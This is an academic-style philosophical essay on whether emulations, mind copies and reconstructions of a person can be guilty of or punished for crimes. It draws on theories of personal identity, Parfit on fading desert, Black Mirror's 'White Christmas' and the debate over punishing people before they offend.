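Mark Walker makes the most direct argument from punishment to a theory of identity in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020). He argues that theories which rule out branching have serious problems, especially with criminal punishment. He rejects Lewis's account and proposes that persons are types, like words or plays. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Similarly, Ada and her emulation would be two tokens of one person.

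Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that a legal norm based on psychological continuity would protect society better than one based on the body. In Walker's example, McCoy wants to kill Hatfield and owns a machine that destroys McCoy's body and builds an exact replica. If the law identifies people by their bodies, McCoy can kill Hatfield and then use the machine, and the replica will legally be a new person who has committed no crime. McCoy believes that he survives replication, so the law would not deter him.

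A commenter in an online discussion of Walker's paper pointed out that the psychological norm has its own loophole. Hatfield could kill McCoy and then have his own memory and personality altered so radically that the resulting man is peaceful and sincerely denies hating anyone. So comparing the consequences of the two norms doesn't clearly favour either. Even if Walker is right, his argument supports only the claim that people can't escape guilt for what they have done by replacing themselves. It gives no reason to hold an original responsible for what a copy does later.

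His theory of types may nevertheless have that result. According to Walker, someone who survives a scan is the same type and the same token as before, while a replica is only the same type. So McCoy's replica can be guilty of the murder only if being the same type as the murderer is enough. But if the emulation is the same type as Ada, she is also the same type as the emulation. Under the rule that makes McCoy's replica guilty, Ada would be guilty of Monday's transfer, and the emulation would be guilty of Friday's theft from the vault.

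Supporters of the theory could reply that Ada and the emulation are no longer the same type by Monday afternoon, because their experiences have diverged. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* likewise holds that identical tokens come to represent different types once their states differ. This reply clears Ada, but it may also clear McCoy's replica, since an hour after the murder his state has changed too. If any change makes a new type, nobody is the same type as yesterday's criminal. If people can change and remain the same type, supporters have to explain why an afternoon apart makes Ada and the emulation different types when a year of ordinary life doesn't make Ada a different type.

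*Hamlet* stays the same while its copies age, so it doesn't raise this problem. Two replies to Walker's 2020 paper criticize the theory on this point. Kochnev (2023), in *Punish no clone*, finds that the theory has difficulty with persons and works of art that exist over time, and proposes an alternative based on Parfit. Mertsalov (2023), in *In defence of the standard psychological theory*, argues that the ordinary psychological theory can already handle copying and responsibility.

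It is also odd to blame a type for an act. Olson objects to the idea that people are patterns because a pattern is a universal, something that many objects can share, and universals don't do anything. The arrangement of chairs in a room can't think or steal. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that people could upload their minds only if a mind were an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. Even then, the blame would have to fall on the particular instance that moved the money, just as scribbling in one copy of *Hamlet* leaves the other copies unmarked.

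A believer in types could accept this and add a rule that each token is responsible for its own acts and those of the tokens it came from. That rule gives the right answers, but history alone then determines guilt. The table compares the theories, assuming in the first row that responsibility requires identity.

| Theory | Petty cash, before the scan | Emulation's transfer | Theft from the vault |
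|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily or animalist | Ada | Emulation | Ada |
| Continuity with a strict no-branching clause | Nobody | Emulation | The woman who was in the scanner |
| Continuity with branching allowed | Both | Emulation | Ada |
| Lewis's multiple occupancy | Both | Emulation | Ada |
| Types, if sharing a type is enough for guilt | Both | Both | Both |
| Types, with a rule about history | Both | Emulation | Ada |

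Only one row gives the employer what he needs, and it would also make the emulation guilty of a theft that Ada committed four days after they parted. Walker argues by asking which rule would be best for society, and his own method gives a strong reason to reject that row. If originals had to answer for whatever their copies did, anyone with a scanner could make an enemy guilty of a crime by copying her and tempting the copy until it committed one.

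### Responsibility without identity

So far the employer has been trying to show that Ada is the thief. He could instead say that she is responsible for a theft someone else committed. The philosopher David Shoemaker has argued that responsibility doesn't require identity, and that we should ask whether an act is someone's own in the sense relevant to blame. Pruss disagrees, at least about first-person responsibility, which he thinks belongs only to the being who performed the act.

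Some familiar cases support Shoemaker's view. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) points to groups whose members think and act together. Many philosophers hold the members collectively responsible for what the group does, and individually complicit in it. Criminal law goes further with accomplices. Capps discusses Alice, who helps Peter to steal. Surprisingly, the law treats her as guilty of the very theft that Peter committed, even though she and Peter are different people.

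Alice, however, did help. When one person is held responsible for another's crime, we can usually point to an order, a promise, some assistance or a failure to supervise. If Ada had asked for the emulation and told it to rob the firm, she would be answerable for the transfer. She could also be answerable if she had learned of its plans and lent it her password. In the employer's case, she doesn't know that the emulation exists.

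The case is hardest when Ada forms the intention before the scan. Suppose she decides on Sunday to rob the firm, and on Monday the emulation wakes with the same intention and carries it out. On psychological theories, an intention fulfilled in action is one of the links that make up a person's life, so Ada's decision is really linked to the theft. If she knew about the scan and planned for the emulation to steal while she sat in a meeting with witnesses, she is as guilty as any conspirator. If she knew nothing about it, she has made a wicked plan but can still abandon it, even though someone else has already carried it out.

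Appealing to control over the emulation doesn't help the employer's case either, because he was the one who controlled it. He started the emulation, gave it access to the money and could have stopped it at any moment. If controlling another agent makes someone answerable for what it does, we should question the employer first.

The employer could still appeal to shared character, arguing that the emulation acted from Ada's own values, so its theft expresses who she is. The narrative theory of identity gives this some support. On that theory, an act belongs to someone if it comes from her central values, beliefs and experiences and fits into the story she tells of her life. Toomey argues in *Legal Personal Identity* that the law implicitly relies on something like this theory, though scholars have largely presumed that private law identifies people by their bodies.

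But Monday's transfer isn't part of any true story about what Ada did. According to the encyclopedia, the narrative theory also presupposes ordinary identity, since a person can make experiences part of her life story only if she was the one who had them. Without that condition, shared character would justify the schoolmaster who caned Pod because she was as wilful as her sister Pea.

An appeal to character also makes the emulation's act unnecessary. If Ada deserves punishment for having a thief's character, she deserved it before the employer ran the emulation, and the emulation's transfer is only evidence of that character. Some decision theorists would add that Ada and the emulation run the same decision procedure, so each can expect the other to choose alike. That may support the predictive route by giving a reason to predict that Ada would steal, but it doesn't show that she has stolen.

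### The confession in "White Christmas"

In "White Christmas," a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a copy of a suspect's mind confesses to police. Reactor's *Technology is the Worst Gift in Black Mirror* (2014) recounts the plot. Police suspect Joe Potter of killing his former girlfriend's father, but he won't talk. They copy his mind into a device called a cookie, and the copy wakes up in a snowbound outpost, not knowing it is a copy. Matt, who is working with the police, befriends it over what seem to be years and gets it to reveal that Joe struck the old man with a snow globe and that the man's young granddaughter later froze to death outside.

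The police tell the real Joe that his silence is pointless because he has "already talked." This applies premise (2) to speech. The copy confessed after the scan, so by the reasoning about Ada's thefts, the confession is the copy's act and Joe is still silent. But Joe committed the killing himself, before the copy existed, so he is liable to punishment for it. The police need only good evidence that what the copy remembers is true, not proof that he and the copy are one person.

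Joe's case therefore differs from Ada's in the way that matters most for the direct route. A copy's memory of something its original did is evidence about the original's past, but anything new the copy does is its own act. If Ada's emulation confessed to taking the petty cash, the employer could check the cash records and punish Ada for a theft she really committed. The confession would not be evidence about Friday, because the emulation's memories of Ada's life stop at noon on Monday.

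*The Constitutional Grey in Black Mirror's White Christmas*, a 2023 essay, considers whether a US court could admit such a confession. If the copy is an extension of Joe, the police have questioned him without respecting his Fifth Amendment right not to be a witness against himself. If the copy is somebody else, it is an absent witness, and the Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right to confront the witnesses against them. The police seem to need the copy to count as Joe when they use its words against him, but not when he claims his rights.

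According to the essay, both objections would probably fail. It predicts that the Supreme Court would be unsympathetic to the Fifth Amendment claim, perhaps likening the copy to existing police software. Joe could argue that the copy counts as his private papers, which the Fifth Amendment protects if they amount to testimony. But courts have allowed the police to take blood, voice and handwriting samples, reasoning that the samples themselves aren't testimony. The Sixth Amendment right of confrontation covers "testimonial" statements. On the narrow definition the essay draws from *Williams v. Illinois*, a 2012 case about DNA analysis, these are generally statements made to accuse someone of a crime. Because the copy thought it was confiding in a companion rather than accusing anyone, its words could be easier to admit as evidence.

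A third possibility is that a court would treat the copy as an instrument and Matt as the expert who read it. The essay considers this more likely than letting the copy testify. Matt intended to obtain evidence for a prosecution, so his report would be testimonial, and he would have to appear in court and answer questions about his method.

Years of simulated isolation are a dreadful way to read Joe's memory, and they would be hard to defend. Matt also encouraged the copy to believe that it was in Hell. A human prisoner treated this way might confess to something he hadn't done, and a faithful copy would presumably be just as likely to. The details that only the killer could know would carry more weight than the confession.

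Calling the copy an instrument also doesn't settle what the police owe it. At the end of the episode, they leave it in the cabin, where it experiences a thousand years every minute. If it is a person, it may well share Joe's guilt for the killing, but no crime could deserve that sentence. According to the essay, a reading of the Eighth Amendment that develops with society's standards might protect the copy, but one tied to what the founders considered cruel or unusual almost certainly wouldn't.

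Ada's employer might like the instrument option because it spares him any argument about identity, but he would have to give up the direct route. An instrument can't commit a theft, so the simulated theft could only be a reading, like the result of a blood test. It would still have to be a reading of something Ada has done, will do or would do.

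## How change over time affects guilt and punishment

A modeller works from a person's past, but any punishment falls on the person later. Ada's employer uses recent messages, so the gap is small in her case. It would be large if he built the model from what she wrote at 20 and ran it when she was 40. Many people think a long gap matters even for real offences, and many countries have statutes of limitations, which set time limits for prosecuting most crimes. So it helps to start with someone who committed an offence long ago.

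### Continuity, connectedness and desert

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that an offender can come to deserve less punishment while remaining the same person. His argument depends on the difference between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees. Ada at 40 is connected to Ada at 20 to the extent that she remembers that year, still holds the beliefs and ambitions she had then, and has kept the same character. Continuity needs only a chain of overlapping links, like the one between Reid's general and the boy who stole apples, so it can hold even if almost nothing connects the two ends directly.

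Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebas do. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth in one line of descent is Quinquagesima. Each person in the line remembers most of her predecessor's life and carries out some of her plans, so Quinquagesima is continuous with Eve. But she has inherited only general abilities from Eve, such as speaking and swimming, and nothing that set Eve apart from anyone else. People who live long enough could be related to their younger selves in the same way.

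Parfit claims that a convict who is now only weakly connected to himself at the time of his crime deserves less punishment than he did then, and may deserve none. His example is a man of ninety, a rightful holder of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Although the crime was serious, the man may no longer deserve punishment. Parfit compares him to an accomplice who was only slightly involved in a crime and so deserves less punishment than the ringleader.

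An obvious objection is that the crime is still just as much the laureate's, however much he has changed. Parfit agrees but thinks this is trivial, since all accomplices are equally accomplices, yet some are more deeply involved than others. His answer relies on his reductionism, the view that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological links. Reid held that personal identity is something beyond these links, that it has no degrees, and that all accountability rests on it. Anyone who agrees with Reid can say that the laureate committed the crime and deserves as much punishment as he ever did.

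The comparison with an accomplice also has a weakness. We blame accomplices less because they contributed less, but the young man in the brawl did everything himself. The laureate can claim a smaller contribution only if we already think of him as someone other than that young man.

One can resist Parfit without believing in souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marya Schechtman's view that people remain the same individuals by living the same human life, from infancy to any final dementia. Throughout that life, other people name, raise and care for the same individual, whom they also come to hold responsible. On this view, the policeman's complaint is against a human being who is still alive. But Schechtman's view allows that some of our practices suit a human being at one stage of life and not at another. Few people would punish a man with advanced dementia for a brawl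 in his youth. So the fact that he has lived the same life may show that the offence was his, but it may not determine what he deserves now.

### Whether blameworthiness lasts forever

Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018), argue that blameworthiness can fade. Their example is Leon, a ruthless conquistador who drinks from a well that greatly extends his life. At 30 he massacres the inhabitants of an island. By 530, after centuries of gradual change, he has the character of a saint, no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. Both bodily and psychological theories of identity count him as the same person, but Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy, because blaming someone means attributing a flaw to them, and Leon no longer has that flaw. He might still owe his victims compensation. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* similarly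 distinguishes three ways of being responsible for a past act: being complicit in it, being open to criticism for it and being liable for it.

Clarke replies in *Still Guilty* (2022) that Leon does have a flaw, having committed mass murder, and always will. He also objects that, on the view that blame fades, a serial rapist could escape responsibility by taking a pill that turns him into a serial murderer who respects other people's wishes about sex. Khoury and Matheson answer a milder worry, that a little charity work might wipe out blame for an atrocity, by requiring deep psychological change, but the pill produces deep change too. Parfit has a better answer because he accepts that the cause of a change in character can matter. But if it does, connectedness isn't the only thing that determines what someone deserves.

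The two sides are closer on punishment than on blame. Clarke does not hold that blameworthy people deserve punishment forever. Prisoners who have served their sentences are as guilty as they ever were, but they deserve no more punishment. So someone can think that the laureate should go free without claiming that he is no longer guilty.

### What people think about old crimes

In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* (2018), Mott tested whether ordinary people's judgments follow Parfit's principle. In the first of five online experiments, 275 people read about John, who drives home drunk one night without hitting anything. Police find a video that identifies him with certainty, either the next day or between three and thirty years later. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was right to arrest and punish him. They then rated how connected he was to the man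 who had driven drunk.

Both ratings fell as the delay grew. The effect on punishment was moderate (β = −0.32), so the delay accounted for about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Connectedness helped predict the punishment ratings, with a coefficient of 0.19, but the belief that John had earned the right to stop worrying about arrest predicted them more than three times as strongly. There was a similar decline in a second experiment, with 277 people, in which a friend criticised John and no police were involved. Legal concerns such as stale evidence therefore can't explain the whole effect.

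Mott kept the elapsed time fixed in the other three experiments, which had 245, 242 and 249 participants, because many things change with time. John shoplifts an MP3 player in his first year of college, and the theft comes to light four years after he graduates. In some versions he stays a punk or a jock throughout, and in others he changes from one to the other. Participants thought criticism and punishment less appropriate when he had changed. In the last experiment, Mott also asked whether John had become a better person. Participants saw the change from punk to jock as an improvement, but that didn't account for their leniency. When Mott entered the ratings of connectedness and improvement into one analysis, connectedness predicted the punishment ratings (β = 0.29) and improvement did not (β = −0.02).

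Mott admits to having found it implausible that new friends and new clothes would affect how people judge a theft. The evidence that connectedness explains the effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. Participants rated punishment before connectedness, so some may have chosen the second rating to fit the first. The crimes were also minor, and Mott warns that people might see a murder as defining whoever committed it.

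The experiments also did not test a change as great as the laureate's. Kevin Tobia had earlier found that people are more willing to call someone the same person after they improve than after they get worse. If connectedness works the same way, people should want to punish reformed offenders more than offenders who have become worse, which Mott says would be shocking.

American law tracks personal change only loosely. Mott notes that almost every state pauses the statute of limitations while the suspect is outside the state, even though a thief who leaves Massachusetts for New York can change just as much there.

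### A model of Ada at 20

Suppose the employer runs his model of Ada as she was at 20, and it steals the $500. The model may predict the present Ada badly, which would weaken premise (2\*), that the original will or would do what the model did. At 20, Ada may have been reckless, broke and contemptuous of employers, and Khoury and Matheson cite a study of people between the ages of 14 and 77 which suggests that many of us change considerably in personality. The employer's case also has a separate fault, which concerns what Ada deserves. She may now be only weakly connected with the person the model represents.

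Either fault can occur without the other. Perhaps Ada would have stolen for excitement at 20 and would steal to pay a debt at 40. The model is then right about what she would do, though she is only weakly connected to the young woman it represents. That doesn't help her, because the theft it predicts would be her own act at 40. Or perhaps she has kept nearly all her memories, friendships and ambitions from that age, but gave up petty theft after a burglar emptied her flat. The model's prediction is then wrong, even though she is strongly connected to the young woman it represents.

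Connectedness matters to Ada's punishment only if the employer wants to punish her for something she did when she was young. The theft was simulated, and nobody took any money when Ada was 20, so there is no guilt that could lessen over time.

But suppose the model, which draws on Ada's old diaries, leads him to proof that at 20 she really did steal all the money from the till of a shop where she worked. It now helps that the model describes Ada when she was young, since that makes it a better guide to what she did then. This is also the case where Parfit's argument for leniency applies, and a more accurate model wouldn't weaken it.

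Even philosophers who think connectedness matters disagree about how much leniency Ada should get. Mott reports that one of them thinks full responsibility requires so little connectedness that ordinary change generally makes no difference. Another counts only the attitudes that produced the act. On that view, new tastes and new friends wouldn't help Ada if she still thought shops deserved to be robbed.

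If the employer only wants to protect the vault, he can ignore connectedness. Parfit points out that whether to reform or detain a convict depends on what the convict is like now. Whether to send a second person into the vault with Ada also depends on what she is like now, and a twenty-year-old archive is poor evidence of that.

### Reconstructions of the dead

A modeller might instead build the model after the original has died. Suppose Ada does take $500 from the vault at 40, is never caught, and dies at 80. Years later, the firm builds an emulation of her and punishes it for the theft. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who failed to help create it, often takes this form. We can assume, as before, that the emulation would be a person.

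On bodily theories, the reconstruction is someone new. On psychological theories, it matters how the reconstruction came to resemble Ada. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such theories often rely on "quasi-memory." A person has a quasi-memory of an experience if someone had that experience and it caused the memory in the right sort of way. If the firm scanned Ada's preserved brain, the theft left a trace there that the reconstruction now has, and that seems to be the right sort of causal link.

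The case is very different if a technician notices the missing money in the accounts, works out that Ada took it, and writes a matching memory into the emulation. The theft did cause this memory, but only through an investigation. Detectives don't become guilty of a crime by picturing it vividly after reading the file. A diary falls in between, because its contents passed through Ada's own memory but include only what she chose to write.

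Parfit is less demanding, since he thinks the psychological links that matter in survival can hold "with any cause," so the strangeness of the technology is no objection. But if the firm fills gaps in its records with whatever a typical payroll clerk would think, those beliefs don't come from Ada. A reconstruction based on messages alone might contain a good deal of this filler, like the digital twins built from survey answers.

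Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory holds, roughly, that a later individual is Ada if it grew out of her, is close enough to her, and is closer than anything else around at the time. *Putting your money where your self is* (2020), which builds on Nozick's theory, calls linking persons across time a fundamental step in allocating blame. Once Ada is dead, a good reconstruction could qualify as her. But if another company with better records built a closer one, the first would no longer count as Ada, and if guilt requires identity, it would no longer be guilty. It is hard to believe that anyone's guilt could depend on what another company has built.

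A theory based on connectedness avoids this problem, because each reconstruction would be guilty to the extent that it was connected to Ada as she was when she stole. But the firm could then choose how guilty its prisoner was. A reconstruction of Ada at 39 would be innocent, because she hadn't yet stolen anything. One of Ada at 41 would deserve nearly as much punishment as Ada did when she stole, and one of Ada at 80 might deserve much less. If her desert had faded by the time she died, the firm could restore it by using older records. Parfit doesn't insist that any of them would deserve punishment. He thinks it equally defensible to hold that, if reductionism is true, nobody deserves punishment for anything.

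The firm may argue that Ada is still guilty and that someone should answer for it. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead remain guilty. Khoury and Matheson hold that people who no longer exist are no longer blameworthy, although it remains true that they once were. Clarke finds this incredible, because we often rightly blame the villains of the past. Fazeli argues in a 2026 dissertation that wrongdoers remain blameworthy after death if they have not received the harm they deserve, and that their blameworthiness can still diminish afterwards.

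Even if Ada remains blameworthy, the firm needs a further argument to justify making anyone suffer. Clarke holds that, if death is annihilation, the dead no longer deserve to suffer, because they can't suffer. If the reconstruction were Ada, she could suffer again, and that reason for sparing her would no longer apply. If it were someone else, the firm would have created a new person to punish her for Ada's theft.

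### Whether Ada should fear the punishment

Suppose that Ada learns of the firm's plan when she is 79. She could have a selfish reason to fear the punishment even if the reconstruction would not share her guilt, because its guilt depends on how it is related to Ada as she was when she stole, while her reason for fear depends on how it is related to her now.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit holds that people may reasonably care less about a distant later self than about themselves tomorrow, because they are less connected to it. Suppose the firm will base its reconstruction of Ada on a brain scan made when she was 41. The reconstruction will remember the theft and have the character that led to it, so it will inherit most of her guilt. But it will have none of the memories, friendships or plans that she has formed in the 38 years since. It belongs to another branch,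 like the emulation that robbed the firm on the Monday it was created. Ada, at 79, has little more selfish reason to fear for it than for a sister who shared her early life, although she would have had every reason to be afraid on the day of the scan.

The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose Ada never stole anything, and the firm blames her by mistake. The firm will build the reconstruction from a scan made on the day she dies. On Parfit's view, Ada at 79 should care about what happens to this reconstruction almost as much as she cares about what will happen to her next year, even though the reconstruction would be completely innocent.

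On a bodily theory that ties self-interest to identity, Ada has no selfish reason to fear either punishment, because she will be dead. Responsibility might still follow psychological continuity, as Olson has suggested. The reconstruction from the scan at 41 could then deserve punishment for the theft even though Ada would never feel it.

Parfit suggests that when someone is only weakly connected to a later self, harming that self is less like imprudence and more like wronging another person. So if Ada at 40 knew that stealing would expose a distant reconstruction to punishment, she could have a moral reason not to take the money, even if she wasn't afraid for herself. The firm would then be influencing her by threatening someone else, as a kidnapper does.

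## Punishing a person for what they will do

The disputes about the laureate and the conquistador concern punishment long after an offence, but Ada's employer wants to punish her before one. To justify this, he needs premise (3\*), that whoever will do X, or would do X, is liable to punishment for it. The first half of the premise covers people who will offend. To test it, we can assume that the employer's model is right and Ada will take the $500 on Friday, although his evidence doesn't support this.

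Kaiserman took Algy, the speeding driver, and Ben, the officer who predicts his offence, from Christopher New's 1992 article. In New's version, which Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells, both men know that Algy will speed at 10:31 the next morning on a remote Alaskan highway with radar but no patrols. Algy radios Ben and says he will pay the ticket if Ben issues it now, but will flee the country if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben writes a ticket dated the next day and takes it to Algy's house, where Algy's wife gives him a cheque. Algy speeds the next morning as predicted.

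New thought that Ben might have done nothing wrong. As Ryan Lake explains the reasoning, punishing someone for an offence he never commits is clearly wrong, but Algy does commit this one. He must be punished for it, and it doesn't matter whether that happens before or after the offence. If Ben waits, Algy goes unpunished. New suggested that only our ignorance of the future, and no deeper moral objection, stops us from punishing people in advance.

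The ticket is easier to accept because Algy agrees to it and because a fine looks rather like a fee. Kaiserman therefore has Ben lock Algy up for a night against his will instead, and release him in time to speed. In this version, Ben still will have no chance to punish Algy afterwards. Yaffe (2011), in *Prevention and Imminence, Pre-Punishment and Actuality*, warns that this may also sway us, because a general rule against prepunishment could have an exception for cases where justice is otherwise impossible. Ada's employer couldn't use that exception, since he can wait until Saturday.

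### Innocent until Friday

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that prepunishment is wrong because it punishes the innocent. Kaiserman asks what "innocent" means here. If it means never committing the offence, Ada isn't innocent. If it means having a blameless state of mind now, Ada's innocence depends on whether she is already planning the theft, and some people who committed crimes long ago would count as innocent too. So the objection must be that Ada hasn't stolen anything yet. But New was asking why that should matter, and Kaiserman thinks the objection merely assumes that it does.

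Williams objects in *Beyond Minority Report* that if people are already guilty of what they will do, a baby is as guilty as the adult it will become, and nobody can pass from innocence to guilt. Kaiserman agrees that punishing a baby for its future crimes would be repugnant, but he finds it equally repugnant to punish an old person who has forgotten past crimes and can no longer feel remorse. Perhaps, then, punishing the baby is wrong because of its incapacity rather than the timing of the punishment. But this doesn't explain how Ada could become guilty on Friday if she was already guilty on Monday.

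A defender of prepunishment can avoid the problem by conceding that Ada deserves nothing until Friday. *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?* (Tomlin 2015) distinguishes two positions that earlier writers had treated as one. On the "Pre-Desert" version, someone who will commit a crime already deserves punishment for it. On the "Debt" version, she doesn't deserve it yet, so punishing her early creates an injustice that ends when she commits the crime, just as a customer who pays in advance is owed the goods until they arrive.

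Both versions have awkward results for retributivists, who hold that criminals deserve punishment. Many people think that justice should be prompt, so if Ada already deserves punishment, the employer ought to punish her as soon as he can. Tomlin doubts that prepunishment is permissible at all, but thinks that anyone who accepts it shouldn't find this further conclusion especially worrying.

On the Debt version, the employer has to weigh four days of unjust punishment before the theft against a short period of unjust non-punishment after it. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that unjust punishment is much worse. An employer who can punish Ada on Saturday therefore has no good reason to punish her on Monday.

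### The chance to change her mind

Smilansky also argued that prepunishment fails to respect people as moral agents. Until Friday, Ada has what he called a "window of moral opportunity" in which she can decide to leave the money alone.

New answered that giving her this opportunity would be "an empty gesture" if we knew that she wouldn't take it. In a passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment* (Milevski, 2014), he said that waiting has a point only when we don't know what the person will do. He also thought that we can respect someone by taking him at his word. Algy has announced that he will speed, so waiting in case he weakens amounts to doubting his resolve. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) concludes that the appeal to respect may favour neither side. The appeal is a clearer objection to punishing Ada in advance than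 to punishing Algy in advance, because she has announced nothing and on Monday may not even have thought of stealing.

Kaiserman defends New with a thought experiment. Algy has committed a speeding offence and owns a time machine. He could go back and burn his car before the offence, but he never will. His unused power to undo the offence surely wouldn't protect him from an ordinary ticket. Kaiserman asks why an unused power to avoid a future offence should protect him any better.

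One answer is that the law requires people to use the second power and not the first. Nobody has a duty to travel back in time, but Ada does have a duty not to steal, and she can fulfil it by leaving the money where it is on Friday. On Monday, she hasn't yet failed to do anything anyone could require of her.

Lake's own objection is that people must be able, at least in principle, to understand why they are being punished. This is one reason the law makes special provision for people who can't understand what they did. If Ada neither intends to steal nor knows that she will, she can hardly see her dismissal as a reasonable response to anything. Lake admits his objection is weaker when the person already intends the offence, as Algy does. But even Algy can say it is still up to him whether he speeds.

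### If Ada's choice is determined

A modeller might say that Ada's chance to change her mind is an illusion, because the past and the laws of nature already determine what she will do. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if their actions are determined in this way. Smilansky argued in *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) that compatibilists therefore have no principled way to resist prepunishment, which is punishing people before they offend. His reasoning, as Beebee sets it out in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism* (2008), is that if we could predict everything, we would know that the offender was going to act freely and be responsible, and we would not need to wait in case she changed her mind.

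Several philosophers replied on the compatibilists' behalf. According to Smilansky's *Prepunishment for compatibilists* (2008), Stephen Kearns thought prepunishment so bizarre that almost anybody could resist it. Michael Robinson, in *A compatibilist-friendly rejection of prepunishment* (2010), objects to Smilansky's claim that compatibilists can't appeal to the fact that the person is still innocent. Beebee argues that even if prepunishment did offend common sense, Smilansky wouldn't have shown that determinism makes a moral difference.

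Lake explains why determinism might not make a difference. Suppose nothing determines Ada's choice, but a time traveller reports that she will steal. Her employer is then in the same position as if he had calculated the theft from the laws of nature. If knowing what she will do makes waiting pointless, it does so in both cases. If her ability to refrain matters instead, many compatibilists would say she has it even if determinism is true, because she would leave the money if she chose to. Kaiserman calls the debate about free will something of a red herring.

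So the employer gains little by pointing out that his model is deterministic. A program that always produces the same output from the same input can still be wrong about Ada. If it perfectly reproduced the causes of her decision, it would give him excellent evidence that she will steal, but we have already assumed he has such evidence.

### Deserving something in advance

Philosophers often assume that people can deserve things only for what has already happened. Kaiserman borrows a counterexample from Fred Feldman, in which a soldier volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve a medal before he leaves. New had used a similar case, in which commanders decorate kamikaze pilots they know will complete their missions.

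The obvious reply is that the soldier has earned the medal by volunteering. Kaiserman answers that if the soldier backed out at the last minute, many people would say he had never deserved it, however sincere he had been. Williams suggests that the soldier deserves the medal for being ready and able to complete the mission, and should keep it if bad weather forces a cancellation. This explains both cases fairly well, because a soldier who backs out arguably wasn't as ready as he seemed, while a cancellation for bad weather is no evidence about his readiness. But if Williams is right, the medal rewards the soldier's present readiness, so the example doesn't support punishing people for future acts.

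On Williams's explanation, Ada could deserve punishment only for her present state of mind. Similarly, Daniel Statman argues in *The time to punish and the problem of moral luck* that New's position would allow punishment for bad character alone, before someone had even formed a wrongful intention. The employer would then not need to show that Ada will ever steal.

Kaiserman's other example is a security guard who apologises before searching someone's bag. The owner seems to deserve an apology for a search that hasn't happened yet. Williams replies that a guard who is only doing his duty does not wrong anyone, and that his "sorry" is a courtesy, like a doctor's before an injection.

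Kaiserman also appeals to Shelly Kagan's whole-life view of desert. On this view, people's fortunes should match their virtue or vice over their whole lives, so it makes no difference whether a punishment comes before or after the crime. But the view could also leave the employer with no reason to punish Ada, even on Saturday. If she had suffered a long illness in childhood, her life might already have gone as badly as a small theft could warrant.

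Yaffe objects to New's comparison between punishment and payment. People can properly pay for goods that nobody has made yet, but under what Yaffe calls the Actuality Principle, a punishment is just only if the person actually commits the crime. The principle rules out punishing Ada for a theft she never commits. Whether it also rules out punishing her on Monday for a theft she will commit on Friday depends on whether future events are already part of the actual world, and philosophers of time disagree about that. Yaffe thinks that judges and juries can't settle the question, so they shouldn't risk punishing someone unjustly. Past crimes don't raise the same doubt, because common sense treats the past as real.

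Kaiserman replies to people who believe in an open future that prepunishment can't arise if there is no fact about what Algy will do. This doesn't quite answer Yaffe, who accepts that a future crime can be certain but doubts that it is already actual. Still, it would be strange if Ada's liability depended on a metaphysical dispute that no evidence from the vault could resolve.

Yaffe's reason for the principle is easier to accept. To recognise a punishment as just, a person has to be able to own the act, meaning that she can count it among the things others may judge her for. John McCain would have been president if he had won the election, but he can't be proud of having won it. Similarly, Yaffe thinks people can feel apprehensive about a wrong they are going to commit, but can't feel guilty about it yet.

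### Duties that come from future wrongs

Victor Tadros defends punishment without relying on desert, and his theory raises a different objection to prepunishment. Punishing one person to protect others uses that person as a means, which is normally wrong. But Tadros thinks it can be permissible if the person has a duty to bear the burden. Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. We may push him if he would only be bruised, because he has a duty to accept that, but not if he would break a leg. If he maliciously injured one of the five yesterday, however, he owes that person more, and we may push him even if it breaks his leg. On this "duty view," punishment makes wrongdoers bear burdens that their wrongs have given them a duty to bear.

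Ada has no such duty on Monday. She has a duty not to steal, but she won't owe the firm anything for stealing until she has done it. Kaiserman accepts this, but argues that other people may sometimes make her bear the burden early. He uses three versions of a story, which we can tell about a mafia enforcer.

In the first case, the enforcer broke one of Sally's arms and both of Terry's yesterday. Sally and Terry now face separate threats of a broken leg, and he can prevent only one of them, getting a black eye in the process. He should help Terry, whom he hurt more.

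In the second case, he hasn't touched Terry yet but will break both of Terry's arms tomorrow. Kaiserman thinks the man should help Sally now and not break Terry's arms. He can't escape his duty to Sally just because he is going to behave badly tomorrow.

In the third case, the facts are the same, but a bystander called Barry can push the enforcer into the path of either attacker, which would again give the enforcer a black eye. Kaiserman thinks Barry should use the enforcer to save Terry. Barry knows that the enforcer will owe Terry more than he owes Sally, so Barry may treat the later duty as if it already existed.

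The enforcer has already broken Sally's arm, so he owes it to her to suffer at least a black eye, and Barry may push him whatever happens tomorrow. At most, the case shows that a future wrong can affect who should benefit from a harm that someone already has to bear.

Kaiserman gives an example that better supports the employer. Someone is about to punch a man, who can protect himself only by pulling a woman in front of him. He knows that she will punch him tomorrow, although she doesn't intend to yet. Kaiserman thinks the man is permitted to use her as a shield. Readers who agree may be influenced by the emergency, since the man has no other way to avoid the punch, whereas Ada's employer faces no emergency on Monday.

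He might find more support in contract law. Under the doctrine of anticipatory breach, many jurisdictions let a customer sue for the expected loss as soon as it becomes clear that a supplier won't deliver on time. Kaiserman thinks the law is making the supplier bear a cost now because the supplier will have a duty to bear it later. Some judges say instead that a supplier who announces it won't perform has already broken the contract. Others say the rule is settled law with no deeper rationale. Kaiserman finds both explanations less plausible than his own.

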